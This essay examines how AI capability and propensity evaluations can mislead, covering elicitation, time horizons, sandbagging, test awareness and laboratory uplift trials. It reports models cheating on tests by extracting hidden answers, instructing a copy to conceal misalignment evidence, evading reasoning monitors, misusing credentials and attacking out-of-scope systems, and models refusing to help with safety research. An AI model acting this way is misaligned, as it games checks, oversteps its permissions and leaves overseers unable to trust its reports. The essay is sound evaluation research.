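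ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness because it tests every company's model under the same conditions, which ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to cope with. That makes sense for ranking models, but a developer deciding what a model can't do should use whichever set-up gives the highest score, because customers and attackers can use that set-up too. Comparing scores from different set-ups also misstates how much one model improves on another. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

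Some changes of set-up have smaller effects. When METR (2026) moved its tests to a new software platform, it compared five models on both platforms. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the old one, but the differences were modest. METR also runs each new model on a small practice set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before the main tests. This probably removes the worst mismatches, but the final score doesn't show how much ability remains hidden.

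### Retries and further training

The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. A tester who tried once would record a failure 95% of the time. METR runs each task six times, and this model would fail all six about 74% of the time. A tester would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

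The formula overstates the benefit of retrying when failures have a common cause. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would have solved 98% of them within six attempts. Instead, retrying would mostly have helped on the tasks with mixed results.

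Retrying also helps only if someone can recognise the attempt that worked. A hacker finds out quickly, because the attack either opens the system or doesn't. A novice with 50 different recipes for growing a pathogen, one of them correct, would have to test them in a laboratory. The 92% figure is therefore a fair guide to the risk from automated hacking but a poor one to the risk from biological weapons.

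Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on selected examples. This can remove refusals, which would otherwise count as failures even though the model may be able to do the tasks it refuses. It can also teach the model how to approach a type of task. According to Barnett and Thiergart, testers have an advantage over attackers here because they may have versions without safety training, or permission to train a model for dangerous tasks, when attackers have neither. The advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights.

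### When the tasks are too easy

Good elicitation can't reveal the limit of a model's ability if the model can already do nearly everything in the test. This has happened with METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of what AI models can do on their own. The time horizon is the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model itself may finish much faster.

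METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of only three hours.

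To locate h, METR needs tasks shorter than h that the model usually completes and tasks longer than h that it usually fails. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, a horizon of 20 hours and one of 200 hours can fit the data almost equally well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

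Adding longer tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. When METR updated its suite in January 2026, it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and had to estimate the rest. Measuring more is slow and expensive. Having two experts attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work, and more if some of them failed.

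GPT-5.6 Sol further complicated its evaluation by cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests METR would use for scoring. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with its basic ReAct harness. It calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways.

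| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% interval | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining attempts are representative |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated | Cheating shows the ability to solve the task |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this probably gives too low a figure, since a model may take a shortcut on a task it could have completed properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it never did. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

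METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research, citing other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. This inference is reasonable, but conclusions based partly on the trend are least reliable for models that depart from it, and those models are the most important to detect.

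METR has since moved towards a wider mix of evidence. For its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a popular AI research competition, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. It said it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold in its policies.

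Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

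These are low scores too, and better elicitation might raise them. But METR learns more from a failure to design a useful evaluation than from a single failed hacking attempt, because repeated attempts do less to make up for the weakness. Someone with a hundred poor designs and one good one would need an expert to find the good one. Reinforcement learning is also harder to apply to such work, because no program can check the answer. That may slow progress, but it doesn't limit what a better-trained model could do.

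### Faulty tests

Some failures occur because the task itself is broken. Even a carefully built suite can contain many such tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53, a total of 40%. Thirteen of the revisions changed only the estimate of how long a person would take. The others changed the task itself, and METR says the problems were generally confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that were too easy to cheat on.

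As models improve, broken tasks account for a larger share of their measured failures. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and ten of them reject correct answers. A weak model that solves 30 of the other 90 scores 30%, close to its true rate of 33%. A strong model that solves 88 of the 90 appears to fail 12% of the time, but its true failure rate is about 2%. Ten of its 12 apparent failures come from the broken tasks, so a developer looking for what the model can't do would mostly find errors in the test.

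The same revision changed the estimates for older models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and random noise. The new estimates generally stayed inside the earlier confidence intervals, so the original numbers weren't necessarily mistakes. But GPT-5 would have crossed a three-hour threshold without any change to the model.

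Tasks that are easy to cheat on create the opposite error, crediting the model with an ability it hasn't shown. So a success is conclusive only after someone has checked how the model achieved it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It also checks whether the model ran out of its token budget, which would make a failure uninformative.

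### When a model holds back

A sandbagging model does badly on purpose, unlike the models discussed so far, which were trying to score well. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that recognises a test of hacking skill and hides its ability so that its developer adds too little protection. The model could then use its full skill later.

Developers and outside testers look for deliberate underperformance mainly by reading the model's reasoning, the text it writes for itself before answering. If a model is going to fail on purpose, its reasoning may show this. In 2025, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that neither the measured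 capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading.

This check works only if the reasoning is an honest record. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions might teach it to leave them out, so METR counts it in OpenAI's favour that the company avoids training against the reasoning. Even so, incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since that suggested OpenAI would notice something worse. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

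Sol's cheating is some evidence against sandbagging, because a model that breaks the rules to raise its score is not trying to lower it, at least on that task. The model could still behave differently on tests of dangerous capabilities if it could recognize them. That is one reason to measure evaluation awareness alongside ability. Anthropic, for example, investigated both evaluation awareness and the capacity for sabotage in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5.

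Testers can also compare a model's results across related skills. If it is excellent at ordinary programming but surprisingly bad at finding security flaws, they have reason to suspect that it is deliberately underperforming. The comparison will miss a model that underperforms evenly across those skills, or one whose lowered scores still look plausible. Similarly, the long-term trend that METR used to judge Sol would not expose a model that deliberately stayed close to it.

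Fine-tuning is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. Testers train the model on correct solutions to the kind of task being tested. If its score then rises far more than the examples could explain, the model probably already had the ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply the solutions, as with known security flaws. It fails when the model may have found methods that no person knows, because nobody can write the training examples.

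### How far an upper bound can go

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model is able to do, but never an upper bound. When a model fails a test, testers have no principled way to tell whether it would have passed with a better scaffold, more training or some new method. A model can also learn from what it reads during a task, so one that narrowly fails each part of an attack in separate tests might pick up the missing skills while attempting the whole attack. They consider this a limit on any method that measures ability by observing behaviour, and they don't think more thorough testing can remove it.

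The argument is right about strict upper bounds, but few deployment decisions require proof that no conceivable set-up could make a model dangerous. A developer has to show only that the people who will have access to the model are very unlikely to make it dangerous before the next review. Barnett and Thiergart allow for something close to this for misuse, where testers could in principle assess the risk if they were better than any attacker at bringing out the model's abilities. They think that testers are not yet good enough and might never match a determined state.

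The main practical response is to leave a safety margin. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond its predecessors. If serious danger began at 40 hours, that threshold would be almost seven times the top of the range, so METR's conclusion could hold despite a fairly large error in elicitation. METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. As developers released new models, a sevenfold margin would last about a year at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one.

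A margin helps only if it is larger than the ability that testers failed to bring out. A sevenfold margin would have covered the threefold gain that OpenAI got from two settings, but not the fourteenfold gain from Project Naptime. This comparison is rough because a percentage score and a time horizon are different measures. Still, it shows why a fixed margin, such as Anthropic's abandoned sixfold buffer, offers little assurance.

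Margins also depend on warning signs appearing before the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could fail. The ability might follow the warning sign so closely that it arrives before the next test. Or both might appear together, for instance because someone invents a scaffold that improves both.

Testing a fine-tuned version of the model reduces the safety margin a developer needs. Fine-tuning removes refusals that could be mistaken for inability, and it makes some kinds of sandbagging harder. It also brings the test closer to what an attacker could do with stolen weights, although a well-funded attacker might train the model for longer or on better data. If a well-trained version scores poorly on a known skill with plenty of examples, that is good evidence that most attackers would do no better, but much weaker evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has thought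 of.

A model can become more capable in practice after its release because people build better tools for it, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can retest it with those tools and add protections if the result has changed. A negative finding should therefore have an expiry date, and an earlier one if the tools are improving quickly. Expiry dates are of little use once the weights are published, because the developer can't add protections to copies that other people run.

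Together, these replies can support a useful practical bound when a model is well short of the danger level, testers understand the skill, and the model's weights are secure. They no longer support one for the strongest models on long software tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's possible time horizons ranged from hours to years, and no reasonable margin can cover that range. Harder tasks could make an upper bound possible again for a while. Testers could also avoid some of the largest errors by using the settings that developers use in their own products. That change alone tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

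The replies are weakest when the danger is the model acting on its own. People trying to misuse a model can use only the abilities they manage to bring out, but the model might use abilities that nobody else has found. It might also cause harm during training or internal use, before anyone tests the finished model. Barnett and Thiergart therefore think that an evaluation can show when a developer must act at the latest, but not that it is safe to wait until then.

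## What can propensity evaluations establish about how a model will behave?

Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to do serious harm, it has to argue that the model is unlikely to try. One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a propensity evaluation has to estimate how often the model misbehaves across situations that nobody can list in full. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces the question to "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Evaluators have to choose the inputs and judge the responses, and doing either poorly can make the resulting rate nearly meaningless.

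### Staged scenarios

A tester can build a situation in which doing something wrong would help the model finish its job. The model gets a task, some tools and a simulated workplace, and the tester adds a temptation, such as someone else's password or a warning the model could ignore. The tester records the model's messages, its commands and usually its reasoning. A simple program can judge the clearest cases, for example by checking whether the model changed a forbidden file. Deciding whether a model's report misled its user is harder, so testers often leave that to another AI model and have people check some of its verdicts.

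In AISI's simulated security tests of September 2026, the rate of completed attacks on out-of-scope software was 29.2% for pre-release GPT-6 Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend on both willingness and skill. Sol might have been as inclined to attack as Astra but worse at it, and GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack, might only have lacked the ability. Counting failed attempts as well would help to separate willingness from skill.

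The number of runs also limits how much these percentages can establish. Both would fit 48 runs per model, with Astra completing 14 attacks and Sol three. If AISI did run that many, Astra's true rate in these scenarios could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, and Sol's from 2% to 17%. The difference between the models would probably be real, but neither rate would be precise.

The choice of scenarios can matter even more. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) put the cheating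 rate of Opus 5.5 at about 30% on a different set of environments. The two results need not conflict, since each is an average over the scenarios that one group happened to build.

In 2025, after testing OpenAI's models, Anthropic similarly wrote that no single team could explore all the useful scenarios. It had tested the models through a developer interface, without ChatGPT's extra instructions and filters, and warned that many of its findings would not apply to ChatGPT.

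Judges also make mistakes. AISI tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research unprompted. Its AI judge reported some sabotage, but human reviewers attributed all of those cases to errors by the judge. peralice nearly made the opposite mistake, dismissing a grader's valid accusations of cheating as bugs because Claude Fable 5.2 seemed so honest. On a closer look, the model had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

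AISI also looked at what models do when they start partway through a course of misbehaviour. Ideally, a model would notice the earlier wrong steps and correct them. AISI thinks models that carry on instead may be more likely to start sabotage in situations its unprompted test doesn't cover, but it doesn't yet know how strong that connection is.

### Audits, real conversations and internal states

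Writing scenarios by hand takes time and covers only misbehaviour that people have thought of. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of this work. A researcher writes a short instruction, and an auditor model then plays the user and simulates the tools in a conversation with the model under test, adapting to its responses. A judge model scores each transcript for behaviours such as deception, and researchers read the transcripts with the worst scores.

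Bloom, a second Anthropic tool, takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour appears. EA Crux Project's *Evals & Red-teaming* cites it as a way to produce evaluations at scale. The website Nexairi Mentis reports that AISI built an earlier round of its sabotage tests on Petri. AISI found no confirmed sabotage in four models, but two Claude models often refused to help with safety research, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training.

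OpenAI gives its auditing agents a large computing budget and has them search for failures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the agents found, among other failures, models using other people's credentials, removing checks that stood in their way, trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings don't show how often a model behaves this way, because the auditor picks situations that are likely to provoke failures. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI gives the same warning and adds that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources.

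Real conversations are better for estimating frequency. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details and the old model's last reply, and having the new model write that reply. Automated graders then look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and an auditing system searches for new ones. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations this way. For GPT-5.4, it registered its predictions before release. Across the models it studied, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be estimated as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were much larger.

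The method can also find misbehaviour that nobody had listed. OpenAI says the method would have exposed "calculator hacking" before release. In this behaviour, a model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and websites that keep changing, and letting a new model act on the real ones could be dangerous. OpenAI therefore has another model imitate the tools. Based on the counts in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks produced about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and one per 740 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, so a drop in total flags can hide an increase in one type of misbehavior. In one flagged case, Astra extracted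 a service credential and used it to read Slack messages.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. They use software to separate these into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. A person or another model interprets each feature from the texts that activate it. That interpretation can be wrong, so researchers also strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes. These methods can help explain a rate of misbehaviour, but they can't produce one by themselves. In propensity testing, researchers have so far used them mainly to study whether models recognise when they are being tested.

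### How many clean runs are enough

For the most serious kinds of misbehaviour, developers hope to see no cases at all. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The conventional upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Bad events this allows in a million runs |
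|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 1 |

A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with about 3,000 bad events a day in a product that handles a million runs a day. That might be acceptable if the event is a rude reply. If it is an attack on another company's network, even the last row may not be good enough, and three million runs of a long agentic task would be extremely expensive.

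The formula also assumes that every run adds new information. Suppose a tester runs 20 scenarios 50 times each. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the scenario, the tester has 20 observations, not 1,000, and the upper bound is about 14%. A judge that misses a fifth of bad events also raises the bound, from 0.3% to almost 0.4% for 1,000 independent runs.

The runs must also resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper behind OpenAI's method, argues that replaying a representative set of conversations makes coverage largely a question of sample size. Still, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. People may also use a more capable model for different things, which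 would make last month's conversations unrepresentative.

Staged scenarios and replayed conversations can make up for each other's weaknesses here. The rate of a rare failure is roughly

(how often the situation arises) × (how often the model misbehaves in it)

Logs can help estimate how often a dangerous situation arises, and staged tests can help estimate how often the model attacks when it does. Suppose a situation like the ones AISI staged arises in one session in 100,000. At Astra's rate of 29.2%, there would be about three completed attacks per million sessions if no filter blocked them. A tester who replayed 100,000 random sessions would have about a three-in-four chance of seeing no attack. The calculation depends on the accuracy of both estimates, and it leaves out every dangerous situation that nobody has thought to stage. But a developer can still use it when three million realistic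 runs aren't feasible.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

A precise rate is of little use if the tester has counted the wrong thing. This is a central concern of the paper on safety evaluations that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026. The paper uses "safety evaluation" to mean a test of whether a model's responses make harm more or less likely, covering both the model's own conduct and its response to users who ask for something harmful.

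Many such tests count refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well but turn away people who need sympathy and directions to human help. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes Anthropic's view that "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure" when a user is in crisis. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and leaves out the operational details. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A developer could make either rate look excellent by letting the other get worse.

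Tests that use single prompts can miss harmful behavior, because people often extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user planning a romance scam, who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look innocent, but the whole conversation points to a plan to target vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has one model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. If the tested model gives an inappropriate response at any point, it fails the whole conversation.

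Attacks can succeed much more often over a conversation than in a single message. The networking company Cisco tested several models with both kinds of attack. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single messages and 24.68% of conversations succeeded. The success rate rose from between 2% and 4% to between 11% and 16% for Claude models, and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the increase occurs because longer conversations give the attacker more chances. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of failing at each message, it would fail in about 13% of five-message conversations. Adapting to the model's answers probably helps the attacker too.

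Anthropic's simulated conversations still need a judge, and the company lists several faults in AI judges. They can miss harmful information, give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer, or pass a response because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends that developers check AI judges against human experts, report the statistical uncertainty, and document the whole test configuration, because even the order of the answer options can change a result. These standards are sensible, but they mostly make a test more accurate and easier to reproduce, and don't ensure that the model will behave the same way outside testing.

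### Recognising a test

Researchers from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and the MATS training programme tested whether models can recognise an evaluation. They gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from evaluations and half from real use, and asked which were which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the results on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on agentic work, close to the human reviewers' 0.996. Scores were lower on ordinary chats, at 0.71 to 0.77 for the best models and 0.81 for people. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

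A model that can answer that question may not think about it unasked, so testers also search its reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This misses a model that recognises the test but doesn't write about it. thezvi believes that GPT-6 Astra was already doing this. OpenAI also counts any reasoning about oversight, a broader category it calls metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

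*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, September 2025) tested a way of training models not to act covertly. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of runs in which it voiced awareness of a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. In a separate OpenAI training experiment that aimed only at capabilities, voiced awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model can thus get better at spotting tests without being trained to behave well in them.

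The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine alignment* reports that awareness of being tested itself reduced the rate of scheming, so it is unclear how much of o3's improvement was real. A rise of 2.2 percentage points in voiced awareness is too small to explain a fall of 12.6 points in covert actions, unless o3 often recognised tests without saying so.

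More models can now tell when they are being tested, and they have become better at it. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. According to Infobae's report on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, each generation of OpenAI's models has become better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data or an obstacle that looks planted. OpenAI warns that it could therefore overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

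### Which way awareness pushes the results

A common fear is that a model behaves well only while it thinks someone is testing it, and there is some direct evidence for this. peralice took a programming environment that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

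*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI. It compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in comparable real sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models also voiced awareness of a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

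The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text the model reads, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they treated genuine warnings as part of an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Six models are a small sample, and the test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but the experiment supports their explanation better than the comparison alone does.

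In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, ones that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the internet. It would do both when a prompt told it that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A tester would therefore have called the model dangerous if the grading was obvious, but might have called it safe if the grading was hidden.

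Given results like these, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by a fixed amount. The developer would have to know what the model infers the test is measuring and whether that inference makes misbehaviour more or less likely.

### What testers can do about it

The most obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of OpenAI's replayed conversations as evaluations, almost the same as the 5.4% for real conversations, while it recognised traditional tests almost every time. For agentic work, OpenAI gave the model that simulates the tools more information, such as the original session and the code repository. This raised the rate at which a model trying to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated ones for real from 11.6% to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

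OpenAI says, however, that a test environment that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that inconsistent tool responses can reveal even a replayed conversation as a test. Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and realistic infrastructure, but Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that the company still considers its measures of test awareness imperfect. Its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

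Realism can also conflict with safety. The most convincing test of whether a model will break into an outside system would give it access to a real one. Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations with internet access after incidents of its own. This makes testing safer but may give a model another clue that it is being tested.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, rather than make the test harder to recognise. Anthropic found features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had grown during training and represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content. According to Longterm Wiki, suppressing them cut the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the feature, and raised its misbehaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. This suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised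 the test. Suppressing features might also cause misbehaviour by impairing the model's reasoning, but Anthropic made random changes to the model's activations for comparison, which helps to rule this out. A commenter on *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Anthropic did not rerun all its alignment evaluations with recognition suppressed, so its main results may still have been too favourable.

Testers can also try to measure how well a model could hide misalignment. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI, proposes testing for "anti-auditing capabilities", such as noticing an audit or planning to deceive without leaving signs in the written reasoning. A clean alignment result is stronger evidence if the model is bad at these tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's system card reports that in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning,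 which makes a clean result less reassuring. Auditors can also practise on a model that researchers have deliberately given a hidden flaw. Redwood mentions a recent exercise in which the auditors failed to identify the flawed model.

Redwood's proposal raises the problem of sandbagging again. A model disposed to hide would have a reason to do badly on a test of how well it can hide, so a low score would be reassuring only if the testers had some other way to bring out its full ability.

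## Do test results predict what happens outside the test?

A test score may be a poor guide to harm even if the model did its best, didn't notice it was being tested, and got a score that anyone can reproduce. A model that answers every question about growing viruses may be of little use to a beginner at a laboratory bench, and one that behaves well alone may behave badly among a thousand other agents. Researchers say a result has external validity if it holds outside the conditions of the test. Running the test more carefully doesn't guarantee external validity, because testers can accurately measure the wrong thing.

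Because nobody can check a score by carrying out a real attack, the best evidence comes from accidents and from experiments that resemble a real attack more closely than a written exam does.

### Novices in a laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). That summer Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran a randomised trial to test whether such knowledge helps beginners do the physical work. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together model rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about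 half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

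The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. After seeing how few people finished, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, though the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

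Written tests give a much larger figure. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. On three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken, the assisted novices beat them. The two multipliers can't be compared directly, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in the laboratory. But the gap suggests that much of a model's knowledge goes unused in the laboratory. Even on the computer tasks, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image for help, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

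One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people pick up only by doing the work. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) offer another, that the models often gave bad advice. They re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, the only one of the five tasks that fewer people finished with models than without. Choosing the right pieces of DNA is purely a problem of reading sequences, so a good model should be able to do it. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked.

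This raises the success rate at the hands-on stage from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That estimate is probably too high, since those who found the right plan may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, the difference means that part of the barrier was the quality of the advice, which developers can improve much faster than people can learn to handle cells. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

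Therefore, neither the trial nor the written tests can show that the models of late 2026 pose little risk. Developers could cite the written test scores as evidence of low risk when models scored below experts, but models now score above experts on most of these tests. A high score doesn't establish that a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, either. Repeating the trial with current models would help, but no comparable trial appears to have been published.

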